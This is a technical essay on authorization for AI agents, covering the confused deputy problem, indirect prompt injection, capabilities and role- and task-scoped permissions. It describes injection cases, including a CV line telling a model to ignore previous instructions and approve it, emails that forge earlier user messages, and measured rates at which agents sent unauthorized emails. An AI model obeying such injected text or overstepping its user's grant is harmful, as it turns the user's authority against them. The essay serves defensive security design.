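# Fine-grained authorization for AI agents and the confused deputy problem under prompt injection

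## How an AI agent comes to act with someone else's authority

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose actions and carry them out through tools. A tool is any function the program offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, changing a customer record, running a command or paying a bill. Most tools reach services that hold something worth protecting, so the agent needs permission from a person or organisation to use them, and it then acts with that party's authority. The agent also reads text from people who have given it no authority, and a language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow.

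Authorization is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. Computer scientists worked out its main ideas in the 1960s and 1970s for machines that many people shared. Those ideas are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent chooses its next action partly based on whatever it has just read.

### The path of a tool call

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice in her inbox and forward it to the accounts office. A developer has already given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the arguments it takes. The model reads the request and the list, then writes a tool call, which is only structured text that names a mail-search tool and gives a search phrase as its argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that "the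 model never runs anything on its own." The program around the model extracts the argument, runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes another call, this time to a send-mail tool, with the accounts office as recipient and the invoice as attachment. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs both the code and the loop on its own servers, without involving the developer's program. Who runs the code matters for security because that party has the best chance to stop a call before it takes effect.

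Neither call in the example contains a password, so the program must attach a credential before the mail service will act. The credential is usually an access token, a string of characters obtained when the employee connected her account and labeled with the kinds of access it allows. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers sending mail, then sends the message. It does not receive the conversation that led to the call, so it cannot distinguish a call the employee wanted from one that a stranger's text provoked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) makes the same point about logs, which show only "a successful, authorized API call" after hostile text has steered an agent into leaking data.

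Designers can choose where the token is stored. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of a hosted agent service, describes an early design that kept credentials in the same container as the code the model wrote. In that design, hostile text only had to get the model to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could open new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the tokens to a vault. The model's calls now go to a proxy, which looks up the session's credential and contacts the outside service. For code repositories, the system uses the token to set up the working copy, and the agent can then push and pull changes without handling the token. This prevents theft of the token, but the agent can still request any call the token permits, and the proxy will make it.

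*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how agents commonly get their authority. People give agents their own passwords. Developers give them long-lived keys that let anyone who holds them use a service's whole programming interface, and often leave those keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents on a laptop run under the user's local account, with all of its access. When an agent acts under its user's name, the records don't clearly show which of them did what, and the agent usually has far more access than its task requires.

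### Who is asking, and whether they may

Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. They used "principal" to mean the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore the unit of accountability.

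In the invoice example, authentication succeeds at every step because the token is genuine. Authorization determines whether the agent may send this attachment to this address for this task, and an ordinary token settles that only in broad terms. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a label such as "email.send" does not specify the task, the recipient or the limits on content. An agent can therefore hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making.

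Zhou and Zhang (2026) use more exact terms in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Authority is all the resources a principal may access and all the effects it may produce, while a permission covers one specific operation. A grant passes part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step.

Their worked case shows why one check is not enough. An assistant prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft and sends the result to a named recipient outside the organisation. To read the records, the assistant needs access to the source. If it uses a hosted service to process them, it also needs permission to disclose them to that service. Review requires authority to share the draft with another principal, and delivery must meet conditions on content, recipient and approval. Permission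 for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent that is allowed to read a document might have no right to send it.

### The parties and what each one holds

In the scheme that Surapani and colleagues use, a typical call involves five parties. The user starts the task and is the source of legitimate authority. The deployer, the organisation that configures the agent, selects the model and tools, provides the credentials and sets the rules. The deployer's limits can differ from the user's. For example, an employee may request something that company policy forbids, or the company may install a tool that the employee has no right to use. The agent interprets the task and proposes calls. It may start sub-agents to handle part of the work, sometimes with their own memory and credentials and with only a partial description of what the user wanted. The service, such as a database, a file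 system or a mailbox, carries out the operation.

Authority should narrow as it passes along this chain. A sub-agent that summarises a document does not need permission to edit it. The agent's own status in the chain is unsettled. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should be a principal with its own identity or an extension of the user that inherits the user's permissions, and expects that the answer may be a blend. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, asks the public a related question about how organisations should handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone.

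Information also travels back from the service to the model. An inbox needs protection because it holds private correspondence and can send messages in its owner's name, but anyone who knows the address can also use it to place text in front of the model. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of the same system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from. The service appears on both. A sound decision about a call has to consult both maps, because the agent may have authority to send mail even when the text that prompted it to do so came from a source with no right to invoke that authority.

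### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model is given to read but treats as instructions. The name dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker with no access to an application could plant instructions in material the application was likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open beside it in the browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

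The same paper described other routes. An attacker can email an assistant, hide text in code that a programming tool imports, or trick a user into pasting a doctored snippet. The attacker can also use a short instruction to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The most important case for authorization that Greshake and colleagues described is a personal assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages. The attacker puts instructions in an email, and the assistant carries them out with its own tools.

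*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simpler example. A recruiter's software prompts a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as a command.

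Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can now close by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the two. Training models to prioritize legitimate instructions and marking outside text as data both help to a degree. On one benchmark of injection attacks, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded, in about 0.1% of single attempts. An attacker who can send email for free can try many times, and after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%.

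David C concludes that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a program that uses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to. On this view, an injection could do as much harm as an attacker could with direct access to the agent's tools.

In the invoice example, one message among the supplier's is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to send last year's contracts to an outside address. The model writes the call, the program attaches the employee's token, and the mail service accepts the call. Nobody has stolen a password, and each check correctly verified the narrow condition it covered.

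The attacker in this account can write content that the agent reads, including emails, web pages, support tickets, shared documents and even tool descriptions. The attacker cannot alter the agent's program, the model, the stored credentials or the component that checks calls, and has no credentials for the victim's accounts. Surapani and colleagues consider a wider range of attackers, including malicious users, network eavesdroppers and insiders who hand out excessive access. The attacker assumed here has little more access than any member of the public, so a permission system should at least withstand such an attacker. An unreliable model is enough for the attack to work, even if it isn't malicious. For that reason, Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision and never as the decision itself.

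### Least privilege, complete mediation and enforcement points

Two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 apply directly to this problem. Least privilege requires every program and every user to operate with only the privileges needed for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The same limit applies to an injected instruction, which can do no more than the agent's permissions allow. Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Under this principle, any shortcut that relies on the remembered result of an earlier check is suspect, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, this means checking each call as it happens, with its actual arguments, and not only the connection at the start of the session.

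An enforcement point is the component that blocks or allows a call according to a policy. It has to run outside the model, where injected text cannot override it. It can be part of the program that surrounds the model, a proxy on the way to the service, or the service itself. Its location determines what information it can use. A mail service receives the token, the operation and the recipient. The surrounding program can also record what the user requested and where the recipient's address came from, so it could refuse an address that first appeared in a stranger's email. It is equally important which actions the enforcement point covers. If an agent can run arbitrary commands on a computer, a check on its send-mail tool does not stop data from leaving by another route.

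Both principles are harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. Nobody can list the smallest sufficient set of permissions for a job whose steps are unknown, and Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Zhou and Zhang attribute the difficulty to planning, because different plans can reach the same goal through different resources, and an agent may discover which file it needs only after reading another. A grant of permissions has to allow for such discoveries while still limiting what the agent can do after them.

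A system also cannot solve the problem by ignoring outside text, because the agent is useful largely for what it reads. The invoice, for example, has to come from the supplier's email. Zhou and Zhang distinguish informing a decision from authorizing it. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, and a trusted directory may supply the recipient's address, but neither can authorize further disclosure merely by being in the agent's context.

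That leaves three questions. How can text written by a stranger cause an agent to act with the authority of the person it works for? Why do permissions based on job roles, a common way for organisations to grant access, make this so damaging? And how much of the harm can narrower permissions prevent, when some attacks need only the access that the task requires?

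## The theory of the confused deputy and how it applies to injected agents

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) to explain what had convinced him that operating systems needed a different way of granting permission.

### The compiler and the billing file

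Tymshare's customers shared a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record this in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, under the name (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

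Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL alone, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

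Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the license. The programmers intended the compiler to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use, so the operating system accepted the request if either one allowed it.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose one of its two authorities before making a request. Under the customer's authority, a request to open (SYSX)BILL would properly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had to protect more than files. The engineers saw no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes it required spread through the system. When Hardy last wrote out the rule for whether a program could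 open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits specified operations on it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a second capability for the output file. The compiler would use each for its intended purpose and would never need a file name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability to pass for that file, and could not make the compiler write to it by supplying its name.

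Ordinary Unix systems can do something similar. The UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* rebuild the solution with file descriptors, the numbers a running program uses to refer to its open files. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler, which cannot reach any other file by guessing a number.

### Ambient authority

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) named the condition behind the accident "ambient authority", meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door with no lock that opens by itself for anyone authorized to enter. Under Unix file permissions, for example, a program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

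The confused deputy problem has a weaker and a stronger solution. In the weaker one, a program must choose which authority to use for each access. This helps only if the program keeps track of what each authority is for. If it tries every authority it holds until one works, it is as vulnerable as the compiler was. In the stronger solution, every reference to a resource also carries the authority to use it. A customer then cannot name a file they aren't allowed to write, so the trick played on Tymshare becomes impossible.

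The invoice assistant from the previous section has ambient authority, because the employee's token goes with whatever call the model writes. The recipient's address is plain text, and nothing in the call shows whether it came from the employee, the company directory or a stranger's email. Miller and colleagues warn that confused deputies are likely when a system passes the name of a resource separately from the authority to use it and later recombines the two.

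In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands that copy a file to show how a program needs more access when it receives file names instead of open files. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. The program must be able to open any file the user might name, so it needs all of the user's access to the file system. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to the copying program. That program needs access only to those two files, although in practice Unix gives it the user's full access anyway. A typical tool call resembles the "cp" command because it consists of text, and the component that carries it out needs enough access for any call the model might write.

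Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly, while its authority includes effects it can bring about through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. In this sense, a stranger whose emails can steer an assistant has some authority over the employee's mailbox, even though an audit of permissions would not list the stranger.

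### A privileged agent and a stranger's email

"Confused deputy" covers two different failures in agents, and the usual repair for one does nothing about the other. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, provide a notation that makes the difference visible. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy attack as one in which a logged-in user gets an agent to access a target for which

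(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The employee cannot read the personnel database, but the assistant can because it does administrative work there. If the assistant runs the query, the employee sees the salaries through the assistant's access. The Tymshare accident happened the same way, with the compiler's license in place of an agent's service account.

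The stranger's email in the invoice example does not fit the definition. The employee may read last year's contracts and send mail from her own account, so (user, target) ∈ R and (agent, target) ∈ R. The stranger is the one without permission, so (outsider, target) ∉ R.

Now suppose the company limits the agent to its user's permissions, so that a call succeeds only if both (agent, target) and (user, target) are in R. The salary query fails because the employee's pair is not in R. The call that sends the contracts to the stranger still succeeds because both of its pairs are in R.

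If "outsider" replaces "user" in the definition, the stranger's email satisfies it, and both agents are confused deputies in Hardy's sense. They differ in whether the system can tell whose permissions to check. The salary request comes from a logged-in user whose permissions the system can look up. The stranger has not logged in, and the call goes out under the employee's name, so the system could run the right check only if it could identify the stranger's text as the source of the call. Siu and colleagues represent this ability as an ideal function that returns the inputs that acted as instructions for a given action. Building one is an open problem, and existing methods for tracing a model's output to its inputs give only coarse approximations.

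They separately define indirect prompt injection as occurring when an action does not serve the user's objective and an instruction behind it came from a source the system has not authenticated. Both conditions must hold, because outside instructions are often harmless. For example, a cooking assistant should follow a recipe that says to bake at 350°F, even though it comes from an unauthenticated website.

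But an attack can also serve the user's objective. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to order ingredients, and text in the recipe tells it to use the payment method ending in 9876. Paying is part of the task, but only the user should choose the card, so Siu and colleagues count this as a violation. Their combined formula for a secure action nevertheless allows it. If H means "the action serves the objective" and S means "the instruction came from an authenticated source", the formula is H ∧ (S ∨ H). This simplifies to H, so the source of the instruction doesn't affect the result. Any check that tests only whether an action suits the task would also allow this attack.

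Some attacks contain no instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) misdirected agents with false data that the agents did not separate from trusted data. The attacks caused arbitrary clicks in browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, and ran the researchers' own code through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

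David C, drawing on an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, recommends that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. In the notation above, a call would also need (outsider, target) ∈ R, so the stranger's email could not get the contracts sent. But the rule would also stop the invoice from being sent, because once the assistant has read the supplier's message it has only the supplier's privileges, and the supplier may not send mail from the employee's account. To be useful for this task, the system has to relax the rule somewhere, and it is difficult to decide where.

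### Capabilities when a model makes the choice

Hardy's remedy depended on someone knowing which authority each operation should use. The compiler's programmers knew this, and capabilities let them specify it. An agent's developers usually can't decide it in advance, because the model chooses the tool and arguments at run time, and injected text can change the choice. An assistant might hold separate, clearly labeled capabilities for the contracts folder and outgoing mail, but the stranger's email can still lead it to select both.

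Miller and colleagues claim only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that resists confusion. The deputy must still keep each authority tied to the purpose for which it was received. A conventional program can do this with a variable that the attacker's input cannot rename, but a model may rely on a sentence in its context describing what each tool is for, which injected text can contradict.

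Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), proved that capabilities have this limit even in very simple programs. They designed a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and the owners are ranked by authority. An attacker can insert any commands into one part of a program, but cannot write directly to locations that belong to higher-ranking owners. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker's commands don't affect the value that ends up there or the attacker could have written that value directly.

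Capabilities pass this test on a simplified version of Hardy's compiler because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to a protected location and therefore cannot pass one to the compiler. They fail on a program whose trusted part is a single command that copies the contents of an unprotected location into a protected one. The attacker can make the protected location hold 41 or 42 by putting that number in the unprotected one. The trusted code uses its own capability on exactly the location its programmer intended, yet the attacker controls what is written there without ever naming the location. In another example, the attacker sets only a true-or-false value, and the trusted code writes 41 or 42 depending on that value.

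Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if trusted code never obtains a capability for a protected location, leaving aside code that the programmer has deliberately exempted. They admit that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking the provenance of every value, including how branches in the program influence it, prevents the attacks without that restriction, and researchers have since tried versions of this method on agents.

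An email assistant is much like the program that copies a value. It needs a capability to send mail, and people use it because what it reads affects what it sends.

What capabilities still provide is a limit on the damage that does not depend on the model's judgment. Miller and Shapiro state the principle as "only connectivity begets connectivity". A program can gain access to something only through a reference it already holds, from a party that has access itself. Anyone who knows how the references are arranged can therefore trace the paths and work out what a program might ever reach, on the assumption that every program involved is hostile. The answer for any given object is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". An injected model is at worst a hostile program, so a "no" holds whatever the model reads. (The analysis covers only channels that the system recognises as communication, and leaves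 out tricks such as signalling through timing.)

Suppose the invoice assistant receives one capability to read the supplier's messages and another to send a message to the accounts office. No email can then make it send last year's contracts to an outside address, because it has no reference to either. Capabilities do not prevent the copying attack, however, so someone who can write to the supplier's thread could still get the assistant to forward a false invoice to the accounts office.

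The limit depends on how narrow the references are. If the model has a capability for the whole mailbox and a search tool, it can turn any name it reads into a message it can open, so ambient authority returns within the mailbox. The model also must not be able to read the capability. Miller and colleagues explain that a capability system cannot confine a program that can send capabilities wherever it can send data. The program around the model therefore has to hold the real references, just as it should hold the tokens, and give the model only labels that cannot be used elsewhere.

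Capabilities are easier to withdraw than critics once supposed. Alice can give Bob a reference to a go-between, which forwards his requests to the real object until she tells it to stop. If Bob has passed the reference to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment. A system could use this to cut off an agent and any sub-agents it started when its task ends. But something other than the model has to decide which references the task needs, preferably before the model reads any untrusted content. Researchers have built agent systems that attempt this.

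### Whether the model can be made immune

David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He advises organisations to treat it as a permanent risk and to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards outside the model. His employer, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave similar interim advice in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that it told organisations not to rely on safety features built into the model.

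*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a different argument, which would apply even to a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and the assistant needs to know whether it is true. An assistant that ignores all such claims will also ignore real approvals. The paper uses a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

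Their formal argument starts with an agent that must decide whether to act on an observation, o, made up of verified facts and claims it could not check. The same o can arise when the action is appropriate and when an attacker has invented the claims. Let p be the probability that the agent acts when it observes o. Because the agent has no other information, p is the same in both situations. The agent therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. For example, an agent that acts on 95% of genuine requests of this kind will also act on 95% of perfect forgeries.

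The proof is correct, but its significance depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that they have not shown that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier able to tell the two situations apart removes the problem. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that an adversary can "always" construct a suitable context. They support this claim with an informal argument that attackers can invent contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them. The argument is persuasive for an assistant that answers open-ended business mail, but much less so for an agent that can only pay invoices matching an existing purchase order.

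The theorem isn't specific to language models, either. A clerk with the same unverifiable letter faces the same odds, which is why companies require a call back or a second signature for large payments. Better judgment cannot make up for evidence an agent lacks, but a component outside the model may have that evidence, such as a record of which messages the user really sent.

Experiments in the same paper show how far current models are from that theoretical limit. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote attack emails against an assistant running on the same model, whose user had asked only for reading tasks such as summaries. The attacker could see the assistant's system prompt and revised each email after feedback, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs. The attacker got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimized emails. The most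 common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user in the thread. The best emails also worked without changes on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

These figures count calls to the send-mail tool, and the attacker's instructions favoured routine, low-stakes messages, so they do not measure how often the assistant would have sent out something secret. The system prompt also told the assistant to send mail directly when appropriate and never to ask the user first, which removed the most obvious way to check a claim. A mail program could often detect a forged quotation by looking in the user's sent folder. The experiment is strong evidence that a model's reading of a thread cannot replace that check.

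A second experiment tested two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authorization. The filters did about as well as guessing, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because the filters saw only the email, not the user's request, and the emails contained none of the phrases that such filters learn to detect. More generally, attackers who can revise their text after each failure tend to get past filters that stop known attacks.

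Training against injection can even backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injected instructions. When the user had authorized only reading and a false claim of authorization was present, the original model sent an email in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. The rates were almost as high without the false claim, at 49.8% and 85.1%, so both models were mostly failing to respect what the user had asked for. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original model. These results cover one training method on one older model, so they don't show what training can do in general.

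Other results in the paper are more encouraging for anyone designing permissions. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a task the user had authorized and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorized. No one was trying to deceive the agent. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Stating the limit prevented most of the unauthorized messages, and a check outside the model could block the rest.

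### How far training has lowered the success rate

The best evidence that models themselves are improving comes from repeated tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model, which dates from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. Rival models did worse, with rates of up to 92%. By the summer of 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The attacks may have changed between the two reports, so the safest comparison is with Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 5.5% in the same test as Opus 5. The previous best result on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to Anthropic, was 2.6%, by its Mythos 5.

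Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If these count as independent trials, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The browser result comes from Anthropic's own software, so protections around the model may account for part of it.

Success rates also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A low score in one setting is weak evidence about another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did not test Opus 5, and its low score on the Gray Swan benchmark does not show whether it would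 accept a forged user message as genuine.

Training has made attacks harder, and a 2% success rate for attacks may be acceptable for a tool that drafts replies for someone to review. That rate is harder to accept for agents that can move money, since an attacker can write to thousands of them and needs only a few to comply. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

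## Why roles give agents too much reach, and what narrower permissions change

Even a well-trained model will sometimes follow instructions in text written by a stranger. The resulting harm depends on the agent's reach, which is every action its current permissions allow on any resource, including actions its task doesn't need. Many organisations set that reach by giving the agent a role they designed for an employee.

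### How role-based access control works

Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to job functions and assigns people to those functions. A hospital, for example, defines a pharmacist role once, and each new pharmacist receives the role's permissions on the first day. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) defined a family of such models. The simplest has users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S, where a session is a period of work in which a user has switched on some of their roles.

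Two relations connect these sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, records who belongs to which role. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, records what each role allows. Each session s belongs to one user, who chooses the active roles, roles(s), from those that UA gives them. The permissions in the session are then

perms(s) = the union, over every role r in roles(s), of {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}.

The user can do anything that any active role allows. Nothing in the formula refers to the task the user is working on.

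Placing a role between people and permissions saves a lot of administrative work. If 200 support staff each need the same 50 permissions, assigning them directly takes 10,000 entries, while a role takes 250, one for each person and one for each permission. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations which found that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership. A manager can therefore move people in and out of a role without the technical knowledge needed to define one.

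A role has to include everything the job might ever require, although an employee uses only a small part of it on a given afternoon. Noyan (2026) points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that organisations accepted this because no administrator could change an employee's permissions before each phone call. The model offers some relief through sessions, which let someone with a powerful role leave it switched off until they need it.

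### Why the compromise fails for agents

Sandhu and colleagues mentioned in 1996 that a "user" could be an autonomous agent, but for simplicity they treated every user as a human being. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that RBAC is based on the assumption that code running under a role behaves as expected for that role. A conventional refund program pays out under conditions a programmer wrote down, whereas an agent with the same permission works out the conditions as it runs, partly from the text it reads.

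The agent also has all of its role's permissions during every task. While it summarises a complaint, it can still issue refunds and open any customer's record, so instructions in the complaint can lead it to do either. An employee has the same excess access, but a strange email is unlikely to persuade them to refund thousands of customers. They would probably become suspicious or ask a colleague, and issuing the refunds would take days.

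An agent can do that work in minutes, which also weakens expiry dates as a safeguard. If an agent makes v calls per second and its token stays valid for T seconds after someone decides to withdraw its authority, it can make up to v × T more calls. At ten calls per second for one hour, that is 36,000 calls. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports a proof by Parakhin that limiting the number of uses caps unauthorized operations at a fixed number, however fast the agent works.

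Sessions don't help much either, because the user decides which roles to activate. If the agent makes that decision, injected text can influence it. A company could define narrower roles instead, but one role per customer would mean 10,000 roles for 10,000 customers, and someone would have to reassign the agent with every ticket. Administrators call this "role explosion", and it removes the simplicity that made roles attractive.

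### Other ways to write a permission

In this invented example, an online shop uses an assistant to answer customers' tickets. In ticket 7731, customer 4182 asks for a $60 refund because a parcel never arrived. The shop could write its refund policy in any of these ways.

| Approach | Policy line |
|---|---|
| Role-based | A member of the support role may refund any customer. |
| Attribute-based | A requester in the support department may refund a customer in the same region who has an open ticket. |
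| Relationship-based | The assignee of a ticket may refund the customer who opened it. |
| Capability | Whoever presents this reference may refund customer 4182. |
| Task-scoped grant | While ticket 7731 is open, this assistant may refund customer 4182 once, up to $60. |

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) evaluates rules about the requester, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances, such as the time of day. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes it for US federal agencies. ABAC can express much finer distinctions than a role, provided the attributes are reliable. Surapani and colleagues warn that a system without a trusted source for an attribute, such as the purpose of a request, must either refuse too much or accept a value from the model whose actions it is supposed to control.

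Relationship-based access control grants permission according to how a user is connected to a resource. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's version, which covers Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. The system stores facts of the form "user U has relation R to object O", so "doc:readme#owner@10" means that user 10 owns the document called readme. It derives further permissions from rules, such as a rule that anyone who may view a folder may view the documents in it. The shop could record the assistant as the assignee of ticket 7731, derive access to customer 4182 from that assignment, and delete that assignment when the ticket closes.

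Checks on individual resources can be fast. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar held more than two trillion access lists, performed millions of checks a second, and answered more than 95% of them within 10 milliseconds. A smaller company may not match those figures, but it has far fewer objects to protect. The harder limitation is that checking an agent's relationship to a ticket doesn't show whether its whole sequence of steps serves the ticket's purpose.

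A capability for customer 4182 would rule out refunds to anyone else, just as a capability would have protected the billing file in Hardy's example. A task-scoped grant also specifies the purpose of the permission and when it ends. In Wei and Xiong's version, someone issues the grant before the work starts, and it names the agent, the task and the permitted effects, such as spending at most $50. It can also require a completed review, specify which sources may supply a value such as the recipient, and set an expiry date or a budget. Wei and Xiong define the grant by effects because permission to call a tool doesn't specify what the call will do.

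Narrowing permissions to each task requires working out which permissions the task needs. Noyan argues that this is practical for agents, though it never was for employees, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. A classifier outside the agent can predict the necessary permissions before work begins. But an attacker who can influence the task description can also influence the prediction, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many permissions when that happens. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that the estimate can be too narrow or too broad even without an attacker.

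The permissions an agent should have also depend on its plan. To check whether the parcel is missing, the assistant could ask the courier about one tracking number or download a month of deliveries for the whole region. A grant that exactly fits the second plan could still be excessive, because the first plan needs less access. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that an agent first look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within its existing grant G (A(π) ⊆ G), and request more permissions only when it finds no such plan.

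### From visible tools to limits across many calls

An agent's permissions can be narrowed at several levels, and each leaves a gap that the next can close. The coarsest level is tool exposure, which determines the tools an agent can see. An assistant that only sorts tickets does not need a refund tool, and removing it makes an injected refund request much harder to carry out. Removing the tool's credential as well guards against the agent reaching the payment service by another route.

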